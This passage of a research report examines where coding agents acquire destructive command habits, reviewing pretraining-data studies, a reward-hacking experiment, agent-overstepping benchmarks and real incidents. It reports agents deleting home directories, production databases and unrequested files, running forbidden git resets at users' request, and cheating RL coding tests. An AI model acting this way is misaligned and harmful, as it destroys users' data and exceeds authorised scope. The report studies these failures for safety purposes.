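Repeating pretraining takes a lot of computing time. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run for their 6.9-billion-parameter models takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The three RL treatments can start from the same pretrained model, so each copy of the experiment needs only two pretraining runs. Twenty-three copies would need 46 runs, or about 920,000 hours at that size. If computing time is proportional to parameters times tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens would take around 500 hours, and 46 such runs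 would take about 24,000.

### What changed when researchers changed the data

Researchers have run parts of this experiment on other behaviours. Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained one model on ordinary web text and one on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. Each of the four models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, only some of which had synthetic documents written for them.

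| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The differences partly survived later training. The models went through identical fine-tuning and DPO, and were then tested with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model trained on ordinary text chose badly in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose corpus included good examples. However, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so a corpus effect measured in base models can change direction by the end of training. The study had one model per corpus, used multiple-choice questions and did not include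 RL.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) adds RL to this kind of experiment. OpenAI used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. On questions like those in the original study, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In tests where they acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. Even so, the result suggests that editing the corpus could change how a model answers questions about `rm -rf` without changing when it runs the command.

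The published experiment closest to the design above is in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which changed both the training text and the RL environment. Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, which means earning the reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. They then trained the model with RL on coding problems, in an environment that either allowed cheating or had been repaired to prevent it.

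The documents were meant to prevent learned cheating from leading to other misbehaviour. Models trained on them did express more approval of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after RL in the environment that allowed cheating, these models behaved worse in unrelated tests than models not trained on the documents. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. Adding reassuring conditions to advice about destructive commands could backfire in a similar way, so researchers need to test the edited corpus together with the RL that will follow it.

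In a second experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor the RL alone made the model reason this way much more often, but the two together did. The change therefore can't be divided into a share from the documents and a share from the RL.

Evidence about programming comes mainly from fine-tuning. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model on 4.4 million Python functions, then repeated the fine-tuning without the functions that an automatic checker had flagged for poor quality or syntax errors. Cleaning the data cut the share of low-quality functions in the model's output from 5.85% to 2.16%. The two versions solved 51% and 50% of a set of programming problems. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, likewise found that a model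 trained on code without detectable vulnerabilities produced code with fewer security problems and comparable correctness.

Improta and colleagues used the same checker to clean the data and to judge the output, so the cleaned model may still have had faults that the checker can't detect. But each fine-tuning run took only about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards, so researchers could run a similar study in which they remove scripts with unchecked deletions from the fine-tuning data and count the deletions in the output. This would show whether fine-tuning can change the habit, but not where the original model learned it.

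*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on flaws in training code, describes one controlled pretraining experiment. Researchers removed code that failed to compile and held the rest of the data, the model's design and the amount of training fixed. The model then wrote correct code more often. Correctness is easier to study than how careful a model is with destructive commands, because researchers can check it without simulating anyone's files.

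### Small models and lost knowledge

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Zhao and colleagues found that models of two sizes settled on different answer formats. A small model may also fail to connect a line of `git status` output with the command that follows. Adding the missing conditions would then not help it, though it might help a larger model. Running the experiment at several sizes would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

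Researchers could test larger models with less compute by adding text late in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them in the last 1% of the base model's training, so researchers could continue training an existing large model on terminal sessions with the missing checks restored. This can't test the effect of removing idioms, because the model has already been trained on them.

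Removing the idioms from the training data could also remove the text that teaches the model about their dangers. A filter that drops every page containing `rm -rf` would drop the warnings and the accounts of lost home directories too. The model might then run the command less often because it barely knows it, and if RL later taught it the command, it would know fewer reasons to use it carefully. Barez and colleagues describe *Deep Ignorance*, a project that filtered text about biological hazards out of a pretraining corpus and produced models that lacked the targeted knowledge. That project aimed to remove knowledge, but in an experiment on destructive commands, the same loss would make it harder to tell whether the idioms had caused the habit.

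Taking the command out of recipes but leaving the warnings about it elsewhere would reduce the problem. Barez and colleagues also describe a similar approach of filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removes an unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities. Researchers should then ask every model what `git reset --hard` does to uncommitted changes. If the models trained on the edited corpus run the command less often but can't answer, the experiment has shown the effect of not knowing what the command does. Researchers should also check whether the models use substitutes such as `git checkout -- .`.

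## What finished agents and real incidents can reveal about the source

Outsiders can usually test a commercial agent only after its training has ended. They can change the prompt, the files and the harness and count what the agent deletes, but they can't run its base model or read its training rollouts. If an agent resets a repository with uncommitted changes in 30 of 100 attempts, any of the origins described earlier could explain that rate.

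How far a piece of evidence favours one explanation, A, over another, B, depends on how well each predicts it:

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

If both explanations predict a rate of 30 in 100, the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing that rate doesn't change the odds between them. An outsider can still remove an instruction to test whether it prompted the command. To distinguish between the other possible histories, they need to find behaviour that one history predicts better than the rest.

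### Vague requests

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a request leaves something out. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task from software operations, such as resetting a branch, removing generated files, dropping an old stash or rolling back a release. Each is based on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or a tool's known behaviour.

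The researchers wrote every request in 32 versions, 2,208 prompts in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared or production system. The files, the tools and the correct action are the same in all 32 versions of a request. The agents worked in containers and didn't have to ask for approval. A program compared the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task needed.

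| Harness and model | Correct action and nothing more | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In most of the other runs, the agent refused or stopped at a plan or a dry run. The paper's headline figure, that 55.8–67.8% of runs cross a boundary, is based only on the runs in which the agent acted.

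Vague targets caused most of the errors. When the request named a unique target, 68% of the agents' actions did what was asked and nothing more. At the vaguest level, where several objects fitted the description, only 9% did. Naming the target doesn't always help, though. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's own testing in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others.

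Danger made almost no difference. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would reach a shared or production system. Using these as the rates for disposable and valuable state gives a state sensitivity of

log(0.655 / 0.345) − log(0.640 / 0.360) ≈ 0.07

That is close to zero, but the comparison is loose because "acting" includes doing what the user asked. An agent that deletes the right branch on a shared server counts as acting, though it has done nothing wrong. Also, only the wording of the request changed to describe a danger, while the files stayed the same. Still, when the agents acted, they went beyond the task's scope about as often in both conditions (54.9% and 54.3%). An agent could have learned this indifference from text that rarely mentions what a command puts at risk, or from containers where nothing is at risk.

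Two models in the table each ran in two harnesses. One of them, Codex-5.1-mini, asked the user questions three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model a tool for asking questions. But the model overstepped just as often in both, because the extra questions, on balance, replaced correct actions and dry runs.

### The same model in four harnesses

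Qu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) that the harness made a much bigger difference in a benchmark of harmless requests. Their system, Overeager-Gen, generates tasks that contain a trap but that an agent can complete using only actions the user has authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five.

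The researchers accepted a task only if scripted cautious and reckless agents got different results on it, because a trap that catches every agent can't be used to compare them. They ran 500 tasks in four harnesses with six models, for about 7,500 runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent triggered at least one trap, for the three models that ran in every harness.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
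|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

For Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied by 26.6 percentage points between harnesses, while the largest difference between models in the same harness was 15.9 points. Agents in OpenHands tend to stop and ask whether to continue, but they still completed about as many tasks as agents in the other harnesses.

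Some of the higher rates are less alarming than they look. Claude Code triggered 14 of the most serious traps with Sonnet 4.6 and 39 with GLM-4.6. When people rechecked a sample of 50 runs, they disagreed with 6 of the 25 that the automatic judge had flagged. Qu and colleagues trace the judge's errors to one kind of task, involving files that change between a check and an action, which Claude Code also failed most often.

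The traps also include reading passwords and changing settings, so the overall rates are a poor measure of how agents handle deletion. In a repeat of the benchmark, agents overstepped in 8% of cleanup runs in Claude Code, 9% in Codex CLI, 20% in OpenHands and 36% in Gemini CLI. This ranking is uncertain because there were only 25 cleanup tasks and each harness had a different mix of models, but the results suggest that agents may still delete files carelessly in a harness with a low overall rate.

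A harness effect of this size doesn't show that the harness created the habit. OpenHands may be suppressing a tendency that Sonnet 4.6 acquired in training, or Claude Code's instructions may be bringing out behaviour the model would rarely show otherwise. A model may also learn during RL to act more boldly in the harness it practises in, in which case training would have caused the difference between harnesses. Researchers could narrow this down by starting with a bare harness and adding the system prompt, tools and approval rules one at a time.

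The user's wording also matters. For each of 76 of their tasks, Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts that were identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. Without that statement, the rate in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The effect for GLM-4.6 was smaller, at 2.6 points, in the full benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied. A test that spells out the limits may therefore measure how well a model follows stated limits rather than what it does by default.

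### A user who asks for the forbidden command

In one *OctoBench* test, the harness's system prompt absolutely forbids `git reset --hard`, and the user asks the agent to run `git reset --hard HEAD~3` to undo the last three commits. Six of the eight models never ran the command. Doubao-Seed-1.8 obeyed the ban in 25% of cases and ChatGLM-4.6 in none. These percentages rest on very few cases, because the benchmark has only 32 conflicts between instructions and most are about things like emoji or the language of the reply.

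Gemini 3 Pro checked the repository, declined the hard reset and suggested three alternatives, including a soft reset, which keeps the changes. Doubao ran `git stash` and `git status` before the hard reset. The paper rightly counts this as a violation, but the stash would have saved uncommitted edits to tracked files, and the reflog would still have listed the commits. Doubao then recommended `git clean -fd`, which was more dangerous because it deletes untracked files, and a plain stash doesn't save those.

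The user had already typed the command, so this test measures whose instructions a model follows when they conflict. ChatGLM-4.6, which Qu and colleagues call GLM-4.6, triggered no traps in Claude Code when the prompt stated the limits and the user didn't contradict them, but it ran the forbidden reset every time the user asked for it. A developer who knew only about the resets might blame forum advice or RL for a failure that has more to do with how the model ranks instructions.

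*OctoBench* also found large differences between harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed every applicable instruction in 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code but only 4.4% in Kilo, another coding harness. Those instructions range from naming conventions to the order of tool calls, so the result doesn't show that the model deletes more in Kilo.

### GPT-5.6 and the home directory

Real incidents involve losses that benchmarks can only imitate. But incidents can't show how often agents cause such losses, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without any. At best, the details of a single case can make one explanation more likely than another.

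OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory the next day, during a cleanup task in Codex. A second agent reviewing the work reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf` on the whole directory. Ticong describes a similar report from the developer Joey Kudish. The model finished his task, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested and passed a wrong or incomplete path to another agent.

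Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the deletions most commonly happened when users gave the model full access with no sandbox and no automatic review (Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then deleted the real one by mistake.

Test scripts often redefine `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, so that the tests don't touch the user's own settings:

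```
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
make test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

This is safe in a single script because `$HOME` still refers to the temporary directory on the last line. But if a harness runs each line in a new shell, the first line has no effect on the third, which deletes the real home directory. The third line would also delete the real home directory if it ran after `HOME=$(mktemp -d) make test`, which changes the variable only for that one command. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, so GPT-5.6 may have made either of these mistakes or a different one.

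Developers' test scripts could have taught the model both to redefine the variable and to delete the directory afterwards. RL may not have corrected the mistake because the home directory in a training container often holds only a few settings files. If the project is somewhere else, the tests can still pass after the model deletes the home directory. Or the model may have lost track of a variable, without having learned a habit from either the scripts or RL.

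Anthropic's models have made comparable mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes the model working in a Unix-style shell on Windows, where it mistook the user's profile directory for a misplaced backup and ran `rm -rf` on it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a clash between variables, after the harness had switched to an older model. Two companies' models could share a weakness because they were trained on the same public scripts, or because both companies train them in similar containers.

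Such accidents also happened before GPT-5.6. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reports asking GPT-5.4 to delete unnecessary files from a project and losing 700 gigabytes from across the drive. Something new in GPT-5.6's training therefore can't explain every such deletion.

OpenAI could test the explanations by giving its saved checkpoints the same session, up to the point of deletion. The real home directory would be either full of personal files or nearly empty, and the harness would keep variables between commands in half of the sessions and discard them in the rest. If the base model already tends to write `rm -rf "$HOME"` after the variable has gone back to its old value, the pretraining text is the likelier source. If that tendency appears only during RL and is the same for full and empty directories, the training containers are the likelier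 source. If the model makes the mistake only when the harness discards variables, a harness that keeps them would prevent the mistake, whatever its origin.

Later user reports can't settle the matter because OpenAI changed several things at once. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, the company was updating the instructions it gives the model, steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. Vaughan (2026) notes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that a new version of the Codex command-line tool also blocked more forms of forced `rm`. Any of these changes could reduce the deletions without changing the model's habit.

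### A Git question in Cursor

In a 2025 forum post called *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user of the code editor Cursor described losing hours of uncommitted work. The user had asked the agent, which was running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the right syntax to help a colleague with a Git problem. The agent gave the correct `git fetch` command and then ran a hard reset on the user's own project. The user later recovered the work in about 30 minutes from the editor's history of each file.

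The recipe in freeCodeCamp's tutorial is a fetch followed by a hard reset to the remote branch. The request also resembled a forum question. A model continuing a forum page would probably write the reset after the fetch, and in Cursor the agent had a tool that could run it.

RL could have contributed by rewarding the model for carrying out tasks instead of describing how to do them. The matching commands don't rule this out, because RL would have acted on a model that already knew the recipe. The harness also played a part. The user had let Cursor run commands automatically, and the settings box containing their earlier instruction not to run destructive ones had disappeared from the editor.

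The editor itself could also have run the reset. In another forum thread, *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy reported losing uncommitted changes during an agent session. A reply attributed the loss to a bug in which one of Cursor's internal operations had apparently run the Git commands. A log of the agent's tool calls could rule out such a bug in the earlier case, but that post doesn't include one.

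If the log confirmed that the agent ran the reset, researchers could ask the model the same question many times, with and without tools. If the model included the hard reset in its written answers about as often as it ran the command, it would be following the recipe in both cases. If it wrote only the fetch without tools but ran both commands with them, agent training or the harness would be the more likely cause. Anthropic could then test whether the base model already predicted the reset after the fetch.

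### Windows junctions and 48,000 files

In September 2026, an agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. One job involved rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links from one directory to another, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent's deletion followed the junctions into the live project, removed about 48,000 files in under two minutes and damaged the Git repository so badly that its history was unrecoverable.

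Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, identifies the agent as Claude Code. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, gives the total as 48,218 files and says the agent had written the cleanup script itself. The three articles appear to come from one developer's account, so they don't confirm one another.

On Linux, `rm -rf` deletes a symbolic link without touching the files it points to. A model that has learned from Linux scripts that clearing a test directory is safe could easily write an unsafe Windows script. If most of its practice containers also ran Linux, RL would have done little to teach it the difference. But experienced programmers make this mistake too. Before Python 3.8, the standard function for deleting a directory tree, `shutil.rmtree`, also deleted the contents of junctions on Windows. The agent may have written a faulty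 script without having any habit of deleting carelessly.

Researchers could give the agent the same rebuilding task on Linux and Windows, with links that lead either to disposable copies or to the live project. They should also ask it separately what a Windows junction is. An agent that handles links safely on Linux but not on Windows probably lacks knowledge that either kind of training could have supplied. If it can explain junctions but never checks for them, its problem is closer to the habits this report covers, and researchers could then look for that problem in earlier checkpoints.

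### Hard resets every ten minutes

*Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026), posted on Hacker News on 29 March 2026, linked to issue 40710 in Claude Code's GitHub repository. The user who filed the issue had found that something was resetting his project to `origin/main` every ten minutes and destroying his uncommitted edits. AIToolly's *Claude Code Bug Report* (2026) repeated the accusation against Claude Code as fact and cited the regular resets in Git's reflog.

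The user who reported the resets had checked the running processes every tenth of a second, seen no separate Git program, and concluded that Claude Code was performing the resets internally. A commenter pointed out that a Git command can start and finish between two checks. Another commenter, Jarred, had looked into it and said Claude Code had no code that ran the reset command. He guessed that the user had set up a recurring task.

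That guess was also wrong. The author later traced the resets to "a bug in a tool I built", which was running on the same computer for testing. When he pointed the tool at a local directory, it reset that directory each time it checked the server for changes.

The reflog correctly recorded what happened and when, but it doesn't record which program moved the branch. Closing Claude Code for ten minutes would have shown whether the resets continued without it. Logging each `git` call and the program that made it could also have identified the tool responsible, unless that tool used a library instead of the `git` command. Researchers should confirm that an agent ran a command before asking where the agent learned the habit.

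### What the behavioural clues are worth

A command that matches well-known advice is weak evidence that the agent learned to run it from that advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that `rm -rf` is what 95% of agents would type if they learned to clear directories from developers' text, and 90% if they learned in Linux containers. Seeing the command would then multiply the odds that the agent learned from text rather than in containers by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A distinctive sequence like the one in the Cursor case is better evidence of where the commands came from, but RL may still be the reason the agent runs them without being asked.

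The absence of a match isn't conclusive either. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, another forum thread, describes an agent that deleted files with `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` and then `rmdir /s /q`, the Windows equivalents of `rm -rf`. The agent could have learned on Linux to clear whole directories and then chosen the commands that work on Windows.

Sometimes the behaviour has no obvious source in forum advice. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a report on its investigation of complaints about its coding agent, confirms that the model sometimes deleted a file and recreated it when it couldn't apply a patch. If the agent was interrupted after the deletion, or failed to recreate the file, the file was lost. Developers who can't apply a patch usually edit the file directly, so this looks more like a workaround for the agent's own tools. The agent could have picked it up during fine-tuning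 or RL, since the method would usually work in a container where nothing interrupts the agent.

If an agent destroys only changes that someone else made, RL in containers without other users becomes a more likely source of the habit, as OpenAI's finding about user edits suggests. The evidence is stronger if two test sessions contain the same uncommitted edit and differ only in whether the agent or a person made it. Otherwise the agent may be reacting to the size of the edit or the file it is in. Even with this control, pretraining could produce the same difference, because the developers in terminal sessions mostly discard changes they know about, and the text gives little guidance on other people's changes.

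A change in behaviour after a prompt edit is easy to overinterpret. If an agent stops resetting the working tree once someone removes an instruction to start from a clean one, that instruction was prompting the resets. Stopping the resets by adding a ban doesn't show where the habit came from, because a ban can suppress an inherited habit as well as a reinforced one.

Users often can't tell whether the prompt has changed. In a postmortem on Claude Code, Anthropic describes a system prompt change meant to make the model less wordy, and a separate bug that took its engineers over a week to track down. Someone who saw the agent's behaviour change during that period might have blamed a new model. Anyone comparing an agent over time should therefore record the harness version as well as the model.

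### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

After an accident, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, described one such exchange in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted under the name lifeof_jer. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting provider. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken.

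The agent's list of the rules it broke may well be accurate, since the session record contained both the rules and the deletion, but it doesn't explain why the agent broke them. A model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting what should come next, and after a furious message from a user, that is likely to be a confession. The model has no record of the pages in its pretraining data or the rollouts that RL rewarded. A claim by the model that it learned to reset repositories from Stack Overflow is therefore a guess that a person could make just as well.

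An agent's explanation can also be wrong about what happened in the session. After deleting the Windows profile, Claude Opus 5 replied "Sorry, typo", but Tom's Hardware attributes the loss to confusion over two ways of writing the same path, which calls for a different fix than a typo does. GPT-5.6 told another developer, Bruno Lemos, that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" on a production database. That account is more useful because Lemos could check everything in it except the word "mistakenly" against the commands in the log.

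Reasoning that a model writes before it runs a command is better evidence of why it ran the command than an explanation it gives afterwards. If it wrongly writes that a directory is temporary and then deletes it, that mistake probably contributed to the deletion. But this only helps explain the decision in that session. The tendency to assume that unfamiliar directories are temporary could have come from build scripts or from practice in containers.

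Researchers could measure how far to trust these accounts by editing a session's record to include a deletion the model never made, then asking the model why it deleted the files. If it gives a reason as readily as it does for its own deletions, it is probably inferring the reason from the record in both cases.
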